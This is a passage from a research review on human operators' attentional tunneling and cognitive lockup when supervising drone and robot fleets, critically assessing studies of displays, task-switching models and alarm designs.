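Iani and Wickens tested the highway with an event that appeared on the same screen. Forty pilots, who averaged 430 flying hours, each made three eight-minute simulated approaches over rugged terrain. All saw the same computer-generated picture of the ground. Half also saw the highway, drawn over it as a tunnel, while the others followed written heading and altitude commands. On the last approach, a weather system on a small map in the corner of the screen changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short path and a detour. Half the pilots in each group also heard a weather warning from air traffic control.

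After the flight, 12 of the 20 tunnel pilots reported noticing the change, compared with 4 of the 20 others. Among pilots who heard no warning, four of the ten with the tunnel reported noticing it, and none of those without the tunnel did. The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots strayed an average of 15 meters from the path with it, compared with 203 meters without it. Iani and Wickens suggest that the easier task left the tunnel pilots with more attention for the weather.

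They offer two reasons why their result differs from earlier ones. Watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, while the events in other studies were complete surprises. The weather map was also inside the cockpit, while those events were outside it.

The result relies on pilots' memories, which may have been unreliable. Pilots who heard the warning reported noticing the change far more often, even though the researchers did not count those who said they had noticed only after the warning. Noticing also made little difference to the pilots' decisions. Without a warning, seven of the ten tunnel pilots stayed on the riskier short path, as did eight of the ten others.

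Iani and Wickens also found that pilots using the tunnel display flew less accurately in the ten seconds after a severe weather system turned, and took this to mean that the weather easily interrupted them. That interpretation is doubtful, because the turn was too gradual to see as it happened and the warning had no effect on flying accuracy. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the tunnel display trapped anyone's attention.

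### Watching two robots on six video streams

The gaze study by Zhou and colleagues is closer to fleet supervision, although its participants could only watch. Twelve people with no relevant experience each saw eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had three streams, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. The participants talked to the robots to stay engaged and explained some of their gaze shifts during a replay.

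The researchers calculated an attraction score for each activity to find out what drew people's gaze from one robot to the other. The score was the activity's share of gaze shifts from the other robot, divided by its share of the time. An activity that filled 10% of the time and received 20% of the shifts would score 2. Precise gripper movements and actions with an obvious goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

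This pattern is worrying for a fleet because an idle robot may be the one that needs help. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. But these participants could not help a stuck robot, so they gained little from noticing one. Operators who had to rescue stuck robots might look at them more.

Participants said they sometimes shifted their gaze deliberately to check on the other robot, and sometimes because something caught their eye, such as a large bottle-like object. Some realized during the replay that they tended to look away once a scene became predictable. When they ranked what had guided their gaze, six of the 12 put the robot's behavior first, four chose visual features and two chose the task. One participant could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or gave them false memories.

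The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how much participants agreed on what drew their attention. It is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For the robots' actions, it was 0.24 across all 12 participants but between 0.54 and 0.70 within groups of four who watched the same setting. For finer categories of movement, it was 0.14 overall. Some of the disagreement may come from the footage, since everyone saw a different combination of clips, and some from how much each person talked.

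SEEV can explain the findings without a separate effect of compellingness, because a robot picking something up is more likely to provide new information than one rolling down a hallway. The findings do not show whether video held anyone's attention for too long, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a plainer display or test whether participants missed anything important.

### Putting the whole fleet in one view

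An operator can also supervise a fleet from a shared map and open a camera feed only when necessary. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built such a system for drones inspecting buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the site with the drones moving around it, alongside a flat map, a status board and a camera view of the selected drone.

Six experienced drone pilots used it in a simulator with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the displays and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots' awareness of the drones' status averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Their awareness of the mission's progress fell much less, from 0.76 with five drones to 0.71 with ten and 0.70 with 15.

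Xu and colleagues did not measure neglect directly. When a drone on autopilot lost its GPS signal during an inspection, it stopped until the pilot stepped in. The researchers could have timed these waits, but they report no such times. They also recorded no gaze data and tested no other interface. The lower awareness scores could reflect fixation, but pilots with more drones also had more failures to keep track of.

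The number of inspection points covered per drone is also a poor measure of neglect. It fell from 38 with ten drones to 32 with 15, but the site had only 532 points, so 15 drones could cover an average of no more than about 35 each.

The most relevant evidence comes from the design process, when early versions of the miniature automatically centered on a selected drone, turned, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots complained that this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom. Even in the final version, drones outside the area in focus disappear from the miniature. A shared view can therefore narrow to one drone much as a camera feed does, although the flat map and status board still show the other drones.

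### Realism, difficulty or distance?

A robot's video feed could hold an operator's attention because it looks real, because the task it is used for is hard, or because the other robots' displays are too far away to check easily. These conditions usually occur together. When pilots in the earlier drone experiments were slow to handle failures during target inspections, they were looking at a camera image, making a difficult judgment and neglecting gauges in another window.

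Realism has the weakest support. Iani and Wickens gave both groups the same realistic terrain, so their experiment could not test it. In *Now you see it, now you don’t* (2018), pilots using a synthetic-vision display, which shows computer-generated terrain, made more errors and were typically seven seconds slower to detect changes. But the paper attributes this to the complexity of the background, which can hide a change even from someone looking for it.

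A task's difficulty can matter even when the display isn't realistic. In the experiment by Van der Burg and colleagues, pilots flew worse when they also had to aim at a moving target, although they saw only plain green symbols on gray, all in the same forward view. Their flying suffered even in the easy version, in which they kept the target inside the circle almost all the time. Adding about 54 distracting symbols had no significant effect. But difficulty is unlikely to explain the misses with the highway, which makes flying easier. The distance between the highway and the event is a more likely explanation, since the highway did no apparent harm when the event was on the same screen.

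The remedy depends on why operators neglect the other displays. Designers could move the displays closer together if the cause is distance, or automate more of the work if the cause is difficulty. Briefly hiding the video makes most sense if the picture itself holds the operator's attention.

An experiment could separate the three by varying each independently. Suppose an operator supervises four robots and has to rescue one. The rescue view is either live video or a plain diagram with the same information, updated equally often. The decisions are either easy or hard, and the other robots' status appears either beside the rescue view or on a second screen, which makes eight combinations. The difficulty should come from harder judgments, not a faster robot, because the operator really does have to look at a faster robot more often.

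The other robots would fail at unpredictable moments, and participants would lose a known sum for every second of delay, so the researchers could calculate how often participants should look up. If participants look up less often than that, and less often with video than with the diagram at the same difficulty and distance, the video is compelling in the strict sense.

A study should expose each participant to many failures. With only one surprise per person, it would need about 80 people per display, four times as many as Iani and Wickens had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 55% versus 33%. Repeated failures are less surprising, but people who supervise fleets expect failures anyway.

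## Is the fixation a limit of the mind or a choice?

Researchers have offered two explanations for cognitive lockup, in which an operator keeps working on one robot while another fails. On the capacity account, a demanding task takes up so much of a person's limited attention that little is left for noticing a second problem or switching to it. On the choice account, people know about the second problem and could switch, but prefer to finish what they have begun, often because they misjudge the consequences of the delay. Experiments with simulated fires mostly support the choice account, though a study of pilots favors the capacity account.

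The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| What changes | Capacity account | Choice account |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for good performance | Little effect if people are already trying hard | Less lockup, if switching pays |
| Training | Helps gradually, as the task becomes easier | Can help at once, when people see what delay costs |
| A harder current task | More lockup | Little effect |
| Being nearly finished | Little effect | More lockup |

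These predictions overlap more than the table shows. A prize can make people concentrate harder as well as change their priorities. A hard task can also give people a good reason to stay with it, because an operator who has half worked out why a robot is stuck may forget that reasoning if they switch to another robot. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that record when people notice the second problem separately from when they act on it.

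### From a heating plant to a burning ship

In Moray and Rotenberg's (1989) experiment, the four hydraulic systems were parts of a simulated heating plant, and the researchers recorded people's eye movements as well as their actions. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) reports that Moray and Rotenberg thought people were slow to turn to a second fault because their capacity for processing information is limited.

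The eye movements are ambiguous because people have some control over where they look. A late look at the second subsystem could mean that the person had no attention to spare or had decided to put off checking it. In a similar experiment by Kerstholt and colleagues in 1996, participants could stabilize a subsystem that had developed a further fault, but most never did so and dealt with the faults one after another.

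In *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Meij (2004) tested the two accounts with a computer simulation of fires on a ship. Participants clicked on a fire to show they had detected it, then diagnosed it and chose a treatment. A second fire could break out while they were fighting the first. Making the first fire harder to diagnose did not delay detection of the second or increase lockup. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants detected the second fire but left it burning until they had put out the first. For a task this simple, that is good evidence against the capacity account.

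Meij also found that lockup fell considerably, but did not disappear, when switching was obviously worthwhile. Switching had to be disproportionately easy before people would leave the first fire.

People who had already put a lot of effort into the first fire were more likely to stay with it if they had nearly finished, but more likely to abandon it if much remained. A simple reluctance to waste past effort would make them stay in both cases. Bogdanov (2026) did find such a reluctance in two experiments with 36 and 89 adults, who became much more willing to invest mental effort once they had invested some. Meij suggested that heavy investment made people feel short of time, and that this feeling had opposite effects depending on how close they were to finishing.

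### One question from the end

Schreuder and Mioch tested that suggestion directly in *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, and the results did not support it. Their 46 participants, mostly highly educated people aged 18 to 35, fought fires in a version of Meij's simulation. To find the right treatment for a fire, they asked up to four yes-or-no questions. An urgent fire broke out after they had asked either one or three questions about an ordinary one. Anyone who finished with the ordinary fire first was bound to lose the urgent one.

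Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 43% of the scenarios when they had asked three questions, but in only 11% when they had asked one. Time pressure made no significant difference, whether they had 55 seconds for the ordinary fire or 20 to 25. Singh says in one place that this experiment found more lockup under time pressure and in another, correctly, that it found no such effect.

Some participants who finished the ordinary fire before turning to the urgent one may have been making a reasonable bet. Putting out an ordinary fire earned one point and an urgent fire three, and participants lost the same number if the fire burned down. The screen showed the time left for the ordinary fire but not for the urgent one. Suppose a participant with one question left on the ordinary fire expected to finish it and still put out the urgent fire with probability *p*. Finishing first would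 be worth 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2 points on average. Under high time pressure, switching meant losing the ordinary fire and ending with 3 − 1 = 2 points, so finishing first was the better bet if *p* was above two-thirds.

With 55 seconds left, a participant could switch, put out the urgent fire and come back for all four points, and finishing the current task first could never score higher. Yet people finished first about as often with 55 seconds as with 25, which suggests that most were not making this calculation.

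Schreuder and Mioch conclude that being close to finishing a task biases people's decisions. But the fewer questions a person has left, the less finishing them delays the urgent fire. Someone who didn't know how long they could leave the urgent fire might sensibly finish a short job but abandon a long one. A cleaner test would compare a four-question fire with a ten-question fire when each has one question left. If people stayed more often with the ten-question fire, they would be responding to the share of work completed and not just to the time remaining.

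The effect of experience fits a choice better than a limit of the mind. Each participant met every type of scenario twice, and lockup fell from 34% the first time to 21% the second. Watching the urgent fire burn down once apparently changed some people's minds, although they saw their scores only at the end. They could also have become faster, but time pressure had no effect, so speed was probably not the main problem. Even on the second attempt, people locked up significantly more when they were nearly finished.

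### More tasks, more lockup?

*The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, the flight-simulator study of 16 pilots, came closer to supporting the capacity account. The researchers varied time pressure, the number of tasks and how close the current task was to completion. Their results suggest that time pressure, more tasks and the effort these demanded made lockup more likely. They conclude that high load may partly explain it.

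The difference from the fire experiments could be due to the number of tasks, since a person fighting two fires has little else to keep track of. But the pilot study measured how long pilots took to start a new high-priority task, and a busy pilot may start late without being fixated on anything. Overload can also make people switch tasks too often instead of fixating on one. Schreuder and Mioch describe experiments by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) in which people dealt with emergencies on a ship. When the load was highest, participants no longer knew what to do and switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required.

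Mioch and colleagues built a computer model in which limited capacity and choice work together. Every goal has a priority, which rises while the goal waits. The simulated pilot changes goals only when

priority of the waiting goal > priority of the current goal + switching cost

and the switching cost goes up when the current tasks need more than about three-quarters of the time available. Suppose the current goal has a priority of 5 and the waiting goal starts at 4 and gains 0.1 per second. With no switching cost, the pilot switches after 10 seconds. With a switching cost of 2, the pilot switches after 30 seconds.

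The same 30-second delay would result if there were no switching cost but the pilot valued the current goal at 7 instead of 5. Response times alone therefore cannot show whether a person found switching hard or cared more about finishing. The rule also does not apply to a problem the person has not noticed. Singh notes that some researchers attribute Flight 401 to distraction and failure to detect a problem rather than lockup, because the crew never knowingly put off dealing with the descent.

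### Did prizes cure the drone pilots?

The main evidence from drone studies that the fixation is a choice is that alarms seemed to work during inspections in 2003, when pilots could win prizes, but not in 2002. Wickens and colleagues attributed the improvement to the prizes.

This is weak evidence, because the pilots who could win prizes and those who could not flew in different experiments, and any other difference between them could have caused the improvement. The researchers also changed the response measure from the time to finish typing the coordinates in 2002 to the time to detect the failure in 2003. A pilot who noticed a failure at once but finished the inspection first would therefore look slow in 2002 and fast in 2003.

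The 2003 data were also too sparse to test each type of failure. The 2002 evidence of lockout was already doubtful, so the prizes may have had little lockout to reduce.

A cash prize did not eliminate lockup in the fire-fighting experiment. Schreuder and Mioch promised 20 euros to the person with the highest score, and people still finished the ordinary fire first in 43% of the scenarios when they had one question left. But the incentive was weak, because with 46 people competing, the prize was worth an average of about 43 cents each. Rewarding only the top score also encourages gambling, and trying to handle both fires was a gamble. A better test would randomly assign people to paid and unpaid groups, and pay the paid group for every second they save on the second problem.

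### A model of switching under overload

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, propose a more general model called Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM). It assumes that limited capacity restricts an overloaded operator to one task at a time, but it treats what the operator does next as a choice.

At each step, the simulated operator either stays with the current task or switches to a waiting one. The model starts with a preference for staying and adjusts it for the tasks' attributes. A waiting task attracts the operator more if it is easy, interesting, important or salient. The current task is harder to leave if it is interesting or important. Salience does not apply to the current task, because it describes how strongly a task draws attention from outside.

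Across 31 experiments, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). When they chose between an easier task and a harder one, they picked the easier one about 63% of the time. For the other attributes, there was enough evidence to determine the direction of each effect but not its size.

The 60% figure explains little of attentional tunneling. It comes mostly from brief laboratory tasks, and in many of the experiments people were told to do two tasks equally often and switch between them at random. Wickens and colleagues suggest 0.7 seconds as the shortest time a person spends on a task. If an operator decided every 0.7 seconds whether to switch and stayed 60% of the time, the average stay would be less than two seconds. The operator would have to choose to stay 99.7% of the time to average four minutes. A general reluctance to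 switch cannot account for that, so the attributes of the task would have to explain nearly all of it.

### How well did the model predict attention?

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM with two simulated astronaut tasks. The abstract lists 56 participants, but the methods section lists 54. Participants had to keep a spacecraft's air supply working, diagnosing and repairing occasional faults, while also guiding a robotic arm with an astronaut attached. Half controlled the arm by hand and half had an autopilot. A decision aid helped with the repairs for six trials, then unexpectedly gave no advice on the seventh.

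A head tracker measured how participants divided their attention. Those with the autopilot gave the air supply 73% of their attention during a repair with the decision aid and 83% when the aid failed. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across eight conditions, one for each combination of arm control (two kinds), activity (monitoring or repair) and trial (the last two).

That figure makes the model look better than it is. In its original form, a task's attractiveness was priority + interest + salience − difficulty. The researchers dropped priority and, after seeing that people spent longer on harder tasks, changed the sign of difficulty:

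attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

The researchers then tested the revised formula on the same data. The eight conditions yielded only six different predictions, because the ratings for monitoring were the same on both trials. The researchers also had to estimate how difficult the repair was without the decision aid, because participants had not rated it separately. A stronger test would apply the formula, unchanged, to new tasks.

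Wickens and colleagues interpret the result for difficulty to mean that people prefer to start an easy task but are slower to leave a hard one once they have started it. They therefore expect more tunneling on harder tasks. But steering a robotic arm by hand takes more attention than watching an autopilot, even for someone who divides attention perfectly, so the time people spent on each task does not show whether they stayed too long.

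The evidence on priority is also harder to interpret than it seems. Participants were told to treat the two jobs as equally important, so the model had little difference in priority to detect. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) again found no influence of priority in an experiment with four tasks. Yet Iani and Wickens describe Colvin's (2000) study of pilots, in which a task's importance strongly affected which task pilots did, while its degree of completion had only a limited effect. The pilots had named both as reasons for their choices.

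Pilots learn a fixed order of priorities in training: fly the aircraft, then navigate, then communicate, then manage the systems. Students in a laboratory hear only once that a task matters, and Wickens and colleagues give this as the reason for the weak effect of priority in the astronaut experiment. A fleet operator trained without such an order may behave more like the students.

STOM also leaves out nearness to completion, which had the largest effect in the fire-fighting experiment. Wickens and colleagues raised the possibility that people stay on a task because they are almost finished, but had no data to estimate the effect. Two years later, *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)* (Wickens and Gutzwiller, 2017) reported growing support for the model and listed six remaining uncertainties.

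### Do some people switch better than others?

If lockup results from limited capacity, people with more capacity should suffer from it less. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg tested a related idea in *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*. Their participants divided their time among four tasks, including keeping a moving target centered with a joystick. They also took a standard test that required reporting the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. People who are slowed less when the surrounding arrows point the other way have better executive control, meaning they are better at resolving conflicts between competing responses.

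People with better executive control did not switch significantly more often. Among 49 people, the correlation between switching and the time lost to conflicting arrows was −0.22. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to slightly above zero, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate relationship.

Executive control seemed to matter more for the timing of switches. The researchers counted a switch away from the joystick task as well timed if the target was close to the center and not drifting away. Among 27 people who did a difficult version of the task, those with better executive control made more well-timed switches (correlation −0.38). The correlation for badly timed switches was weaker (−0.20) and not significant. When the researchers split the 27 into two groups, only the group with better control switched more often at good moments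 than at bad ones. The subgroup is small, but the finding makes sense for fleets, where an operator risks less by leaving a robot just after stopping it safely than by leaving it moving.

Working memory has a less obvious role. Gutzwiller and colleagues cite a study by Butler, Arrington and Weywadt (2011) that found no relationship between working-memory capacity and how often people switched tasks. Capacity may matter only when people are close to its limit. *The Relationship Between Individual Differences in Switching Performance and Task Engagement* (Clegg and Wickens, 2016) found that people's switching ability was related to what they then did within the tasks only when both tasks were demanding. None of these studies measured how long people neglected an urgent problem, so they provide little basis for choosing fleet operators by their test scores.

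### What would help?

If operators lack the mental capacity to switch, designers could make each rescue less demanding by automating part of it, simplifying the controls or keeping a record of what the operator has already worked out, so that leaving is easier. A clearer signal from the other robots might also help, but it would help much less if operators already know about the second problem and have decided to finish the current rescue first. Those operators need to know the consequences of delay, such as how soon the waiting robot will block a road.

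Schreuder and Mioch argue that tools for choosing the most urgent task matter more than tools for reducing workload. They also warn that people may ignore these tools' advice when they have nearly finished a task, which is just when they need it. Training could address this by letting operators finish a rescue in a simulator and then showing them what happened to the other robots. Employers should also check their incentives, because an operator whose bonus depends on the number of rescues completed has a good reason not to leave one unfinished.

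Operators could also decide in advance when to reconsider. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) reports three experiments, two based on poker, in which people who had planned to stop and think at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course. A fleet operator might plan to check the other robots whenever a rescue has lasted 30 seconds. An operator too absorbed to keep track of the time would also need a reminder.

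Dividing the work between two people could help whether the fixation is a limit of the mind or a choice. *Cognitive Lockup*, an article on aviation safety, recommends that a captain dealing with a malfunction hand control of the aircraft to the first officer. In a fleet, one person could take over a difficult rescue while another watches everything else. This takes extra staff time, and it works only if the person watching the fleet does not start helping with the rescue. On Flight 401, the captain and first officer both became involved with the jammed light.

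## Do alarms break the fixation?

A reliable alarm can interrupt an absorbed operator. In the most direct test, student pilots inspecting a target took an average of 19 seconds to look at a failing gauge without an alarm and 4.5 seconds with one. When the alarm often sounded for no reason, they took 16 seconds. Most other alarm studies timed people who were free to respond, so they cannot show whether an alarm would pull an operator away from a difficult rescue.

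### What an alarm has to do

For an alarm to work, the operator has to sense it, notice it while thinking about something else, leave the current task at least for a glance, and find the unit with the problem. Each type of alarm has its own weak points:

| What the operator must do | Sound | Touch | Light or icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the signal | Other sounds can mask it | A loose or faulty device can weaken it | The operator may be looking elsewhere |
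| Notice it | Hard mental work can leave it unheard | A constant buzz may fade into the background | Clutter can hide it |
| Leave the current task | The operator may distrust the alarm or want to finish first | Same | Same |
| Find the unit | A plain beep does not identify it | A plain buzz does not identify it | An icon next to the unit identifies it |

A slow response to an alarm does not by itself show why the operator was slow. The crew of Flight 401 may not have noticed the altitude chime, or one of them may have noticed it and dismissed it.

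### Hearing without noticing

To find out at what stage people miss alarms, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, recorded the brain activity of students at a French aeronautics institute. The students watched short clips of a cockpit display and decided whether the aircraft could land. One of two tones played during each clip, and they had to report the higher one. When the landing decision was hard, they failed to report more than 31% of the higher tones.

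The brain's early response to the tones, which reflects activity in the hearing areas, was no weaker when the decision was hard. A later response, which normally appears 300 to 600 milliseconds after a sound and depends on attention, was much weaker. The students apparently sensed the tones without fully noticing them.

The 31% probably overstates how many tones went unnoticed. The two tones were close in pitch, at 1,900 and 1,950 hertz, so a student could hear the higher one and mistake it for the lower one. The students also had only two seconds after each clip to answer the landing question and then report the tone, so some may have run out of time.

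In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) used tones an octave apart, which are much easier to distinguish. Twenty students guided simulated aircraft along a corridor and pressed a button whenever they heard the higher tone. They missed 29% of these tones while guiding one aircraft and 46% while guiding two, compared with about 2% when they had nothing else to do. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a session, so fatigue may explain part of the increase. The number of other aircraft on the screen made no difference, which suggests the mental work mattered more than the visual clutter.

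Neither experiment shows that people were tunneling. In the air-traffic experiment, mistakes with the aircraft lowered an on-screen score but missed tones did not, so the students had some reason to neglect the tones. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, but the students' pupils were smaller just before the tones they missed. Causse and colleagues interpret this as a momentary lapse in attention. An operator engrossed in a rescue would more likely have wide pupils.

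The kind of work also matters. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only 7 did during a harder one. Murphy and colleagues did not find this effect in four experiments that used listening tasks. An operator may therefore be more likely to miss an alarm when conducting a rescue by video feed than by radio, although nobody has tested this with fleets.

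### Producing tunneling on demand

NASA's touchpad task, in which people memorize sequences while listening for their call sign, lets researchers test an alarm many times on the same person. The sequences got longer after two correct answers in a row and shorter after a mistake, which kept the task demanding for everyone. In the first of two experiments, researchers played the call sign 200 times to each of ten people, who on average missed it more than a third of the time.

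Begault and colleagues found no significant benefit from playing call signs through one ear only, separate from the other sounds, although they had expected people to hear them better that way. People detected 61% to 64% of the call signs through one ear and about 65% through both. Ten people are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the method let the researchers test a design change on people who were already missing many signals.

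The researchers attribute the misses to the feedback, which rewarded only the memory task. Their evidence is that six other people did not memorize significantly better when they had no call signs to listen for. But those six received the same feedback with and without the call signs, so the comparison cannot show what effect the feedback had. The researchers also assumed, but did not test, that people would detect nearly every call sign if they had nothing else to do.

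Both gaps are easy to fill. Researchers could replace the call sign with the alarm they want to test and have each person do the task with the feedback, do it without the feedback, and respond to the alarm alone. They should pay participants for every alarm they answer, so that ignoring one is a mistake and not a sensible choice. An alarm that breaks the fixation would work nearly as well with the feedback as without it, whereas one that is merely loud or clear might improve detection overall but still lose much of its effect when people are absorbed.

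### A sound that follows the drone

Most alarms sound once, after something has gone wrong. A continuous sound can instead change with the state of the vehicle, much as a hospital monitor's beeps follow a patient's pulse. *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Donmez, Cummings and Graham, 2009) compared the two at MIT. In a simulator, 39 military personnel supervised one drone in one mission and four in another. In each mission, a drone drifted off course four times and fell behind schedule for a target four times.

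Some participants heard a single beep of about 8 milliseconds when a drone left its planned line. Others heard a continuous sound like wind that grew louder as the drone strayed. With four drones, the sound followed whichever was furthest off course. When a drone was going to be late, participants heard either a single beep or a change in a continuous chord. They also had to listen to radio chatter and click a button whenever they heard the word "push".

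Participants with the wind sound corrected drift 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner than those with the beep, whether they had one drone or four. Some of this difference probably arose because the wind sound began to change before the drone had left its line, while the beep came only afterward. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Graham and Cummings, 2007), mentions a participant who saw drones drifting but waited for the beep before acting.

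Participants responded most slowly to late drones when the wind sound signaled drift and a single beep signaled lateness. Both papers suggest that the wind masked the beep. Participants who had the wind sound and the continuous chord responded faster, probably because the chord kept playing until they dealt with the problem.

Masking may be only part of the explanation, because the wind sound slowed responses to lateness only when participants had four drones, even though the sounds were the same with one. Perhaps participants could see from a single drone's timeline that it was late without needing the beep, but relied on the beep more when they had four timelines to watch.

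Masking may also have occurred in the other direction, with the continuous chord for lateness hiding the single beep for drift. Participants missed only nine of the 312 drifts, but six of those misses were in the group that had this combination of sounds. This group missed 7.5% of its drifts, compared with 1.3% in the other groups. Graham and Cummings found no significant difference between the groups, and with so few misses, the gap could easily be due to chance.

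Participants had complaints about both designs. About two-thirds of those who had a single beep said it was hard to tell from the background noise. Several participants, including Air Force pilots, did not want to listen to constant noise for hours. Hearing also varies. Graham and Cummings excluded an officer with hearing loss who could not tell apart the sounds of small and large deviations.

The experiment provides little evidence about fixation. The drifts and delays did not coincide with an absorbing task, and the radio chatter kept participants busy without giving them a reason to keep their attention on one drone. Donmez and colleagues also had no group without alarms, so they could show only that participants responded faster to one alarm than to another. Neither kind of sound identified the affected drone, so participants had to search for it on the screen, which would take longer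 with a larger fleet.

### A buzz on the wrist

Other sounds cannot drown out an alarm that operators feel by touch. Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) tested such alarms in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, a pilot study with 13 participants, most of them from the researchers' own laboratory. The researchers used data from 12 of them. Participants supervised four simulated drones while wearing a wristband that vibrated when a drone drifted off course and a vest that inflated when one was running late.

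In one mission, the wristband buzzed throughout, harder and more often as a drone strayed. In the other, it buzzed once when a drone was ten degrees off course. Participants corrected drift 2.5 seconds sooner with the constant buzz (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7 seconds). As with the wind sound, they could feel the drift building before the single buzz would have come. Most still preferred the single buzz, and some believed the constant one slowed them down.

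After the researchers removed five responses of 34 to 42 seconds, participants responded to late drones 1.7 seconds sooner when the vest inflated for two seconds than when it stayed inflated until they acted. Four of the removed responses were to the two-second signal. The remaining responses averaged only a few seconds, so putting the five back would erase the advantage and probably reverse it.

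There were reasons to remove them, since the vest had failed to inflate once and inflated slowly another time, and one participant could hardly feel it. But a fleet operator's vest could also fail or fit badly, and an operator who misses a brief signal cannot go back to it. When the aim is to break a fixation, the rare response that takes more than half a minute matters more than a difference of a second or two in the average response time.

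Participants in this study, who felt vibration alarms, showed no more attentional tunneling than those who heard sound alarms. Both groups had the same drones and radio chatter, and again nobody worked without alarms. The study supports trying vibration alarms where operators work in noise, but it doesn't show that vibration can break an operator's fixation on a rescue.

### Fault indicators on the screen

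*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports some of the largest improvements. Five men who had operated military drones for four to seven years monitored the health of simulated ones. At first, the screen showed one drone at a time, and the operators had to compare its 13 readings with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per drone, so a full round of five drones would take 25 minutes. The operators found most faults late.

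The researchers then put all the drones on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, a warning (5% outside its normal range) or a fault. Operators noticed most faults within about five seconds and checked a drone in two minutes. They did equally well with ten drones. In a later version, each drone had a single status icon on the map and an alert for leaving its route. Operators then noticed a drone off its route in five seconds instead of three minutes, and could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

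These gains came from several changes at once. The operators could see every drone, no longer had to remember the normal ranges, and had more practice each time, because the same five people tried every version in the same order. But the improvement from minutes to seconds is too large for practice alone to explain.

The operators had no other task to absorb them. When ten operators had three drones and real mission work, such as guarding a building and following a suspicious vehicle, seven gave up before the end. In another test, some operators with four video feeds ignored one or more of them. An operator who spots an icon in five seconds while watching for icons might take much longer to notice it during a difficult chase.

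One of the health displays may even have encouraged fixation by making diagnosis more rewarding, which gave operators another reason to stay with one drone. Porat and colleagues added graphs of each reading over time to help operators find the cause of a fault. This had taken 13 minutes on average, but with the graphs it took under five minutes in 95% of cases. However, operators could then supervise only about ten drones, because they spent more of their attention on finding causes and did not have time to examine every fault. The researchers did not measure whether the faster diagnosis justified this limit.

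### Pilots in the middle of an inspection

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, came closest to testing alarms on operators absorbed in another task. They recruited 39 student pilots, although their statistics imply that the main analyses included only about 30. Each pilot flew one simulated drone, and some of its ten gauge failures began while the pilot was inspecting a target. Earlier Illinois experiments gave mixed results on whether audible alarms helped at such moments, but this time the researchers also tracked the pilots' eyes.

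One group of pilots had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Failures detected during inspections | Response time during inspections | Time to first look at the gauges | Ground targets detected in routine flight |
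|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 89% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 82% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 75% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s | 61% |

Pilots with the perfect alarm plainly interrupted their inspections. How much the alarm helped is less certain, because pilots without one apparently responded in 11.5 seconds but did not look at the gauges for 19 seconds. Pilots would normally have to look at a gauge to identify its failure, so the two figures probably come from different sets of cases. The response times suggest that the alarm saved about 7 seconds rather than 14.5.

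The perfect alarm cut response time by 6.6 seconds during inspections, but it also saved 5 seconds in routine flight, when pilots were free to respond, cutting the time from 7.2 to 2.2 seconds. Only the extra 1.6 seconds could have come from breaking the fixation, and the researchers report no separate test of that difference. Even with the perfect alarm, pilots responded 2.6 seconds more slowly during inspections than in routine flight.

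These pilots were absorbed but not necessarily tunneling, because finishing part of an inspection first may have done no harm, as in the earlier Illinois experiments. They also had only one drone and one set of gauges, so they did not need the alarm to show them where to look.

### False alarms and missed faults

An alarm set to sound on weaker evidence misses fewer faults but gives more false alarms. Researchers use two terms from Meyer to describe how these errors affect people. Compliance is how readily people respond when the alarm sounds, and reliance is how far they trust that nothing is wrong when it is silent and continue with other work. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

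*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two drone experiments with 32 and 24 participants. When alarms were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

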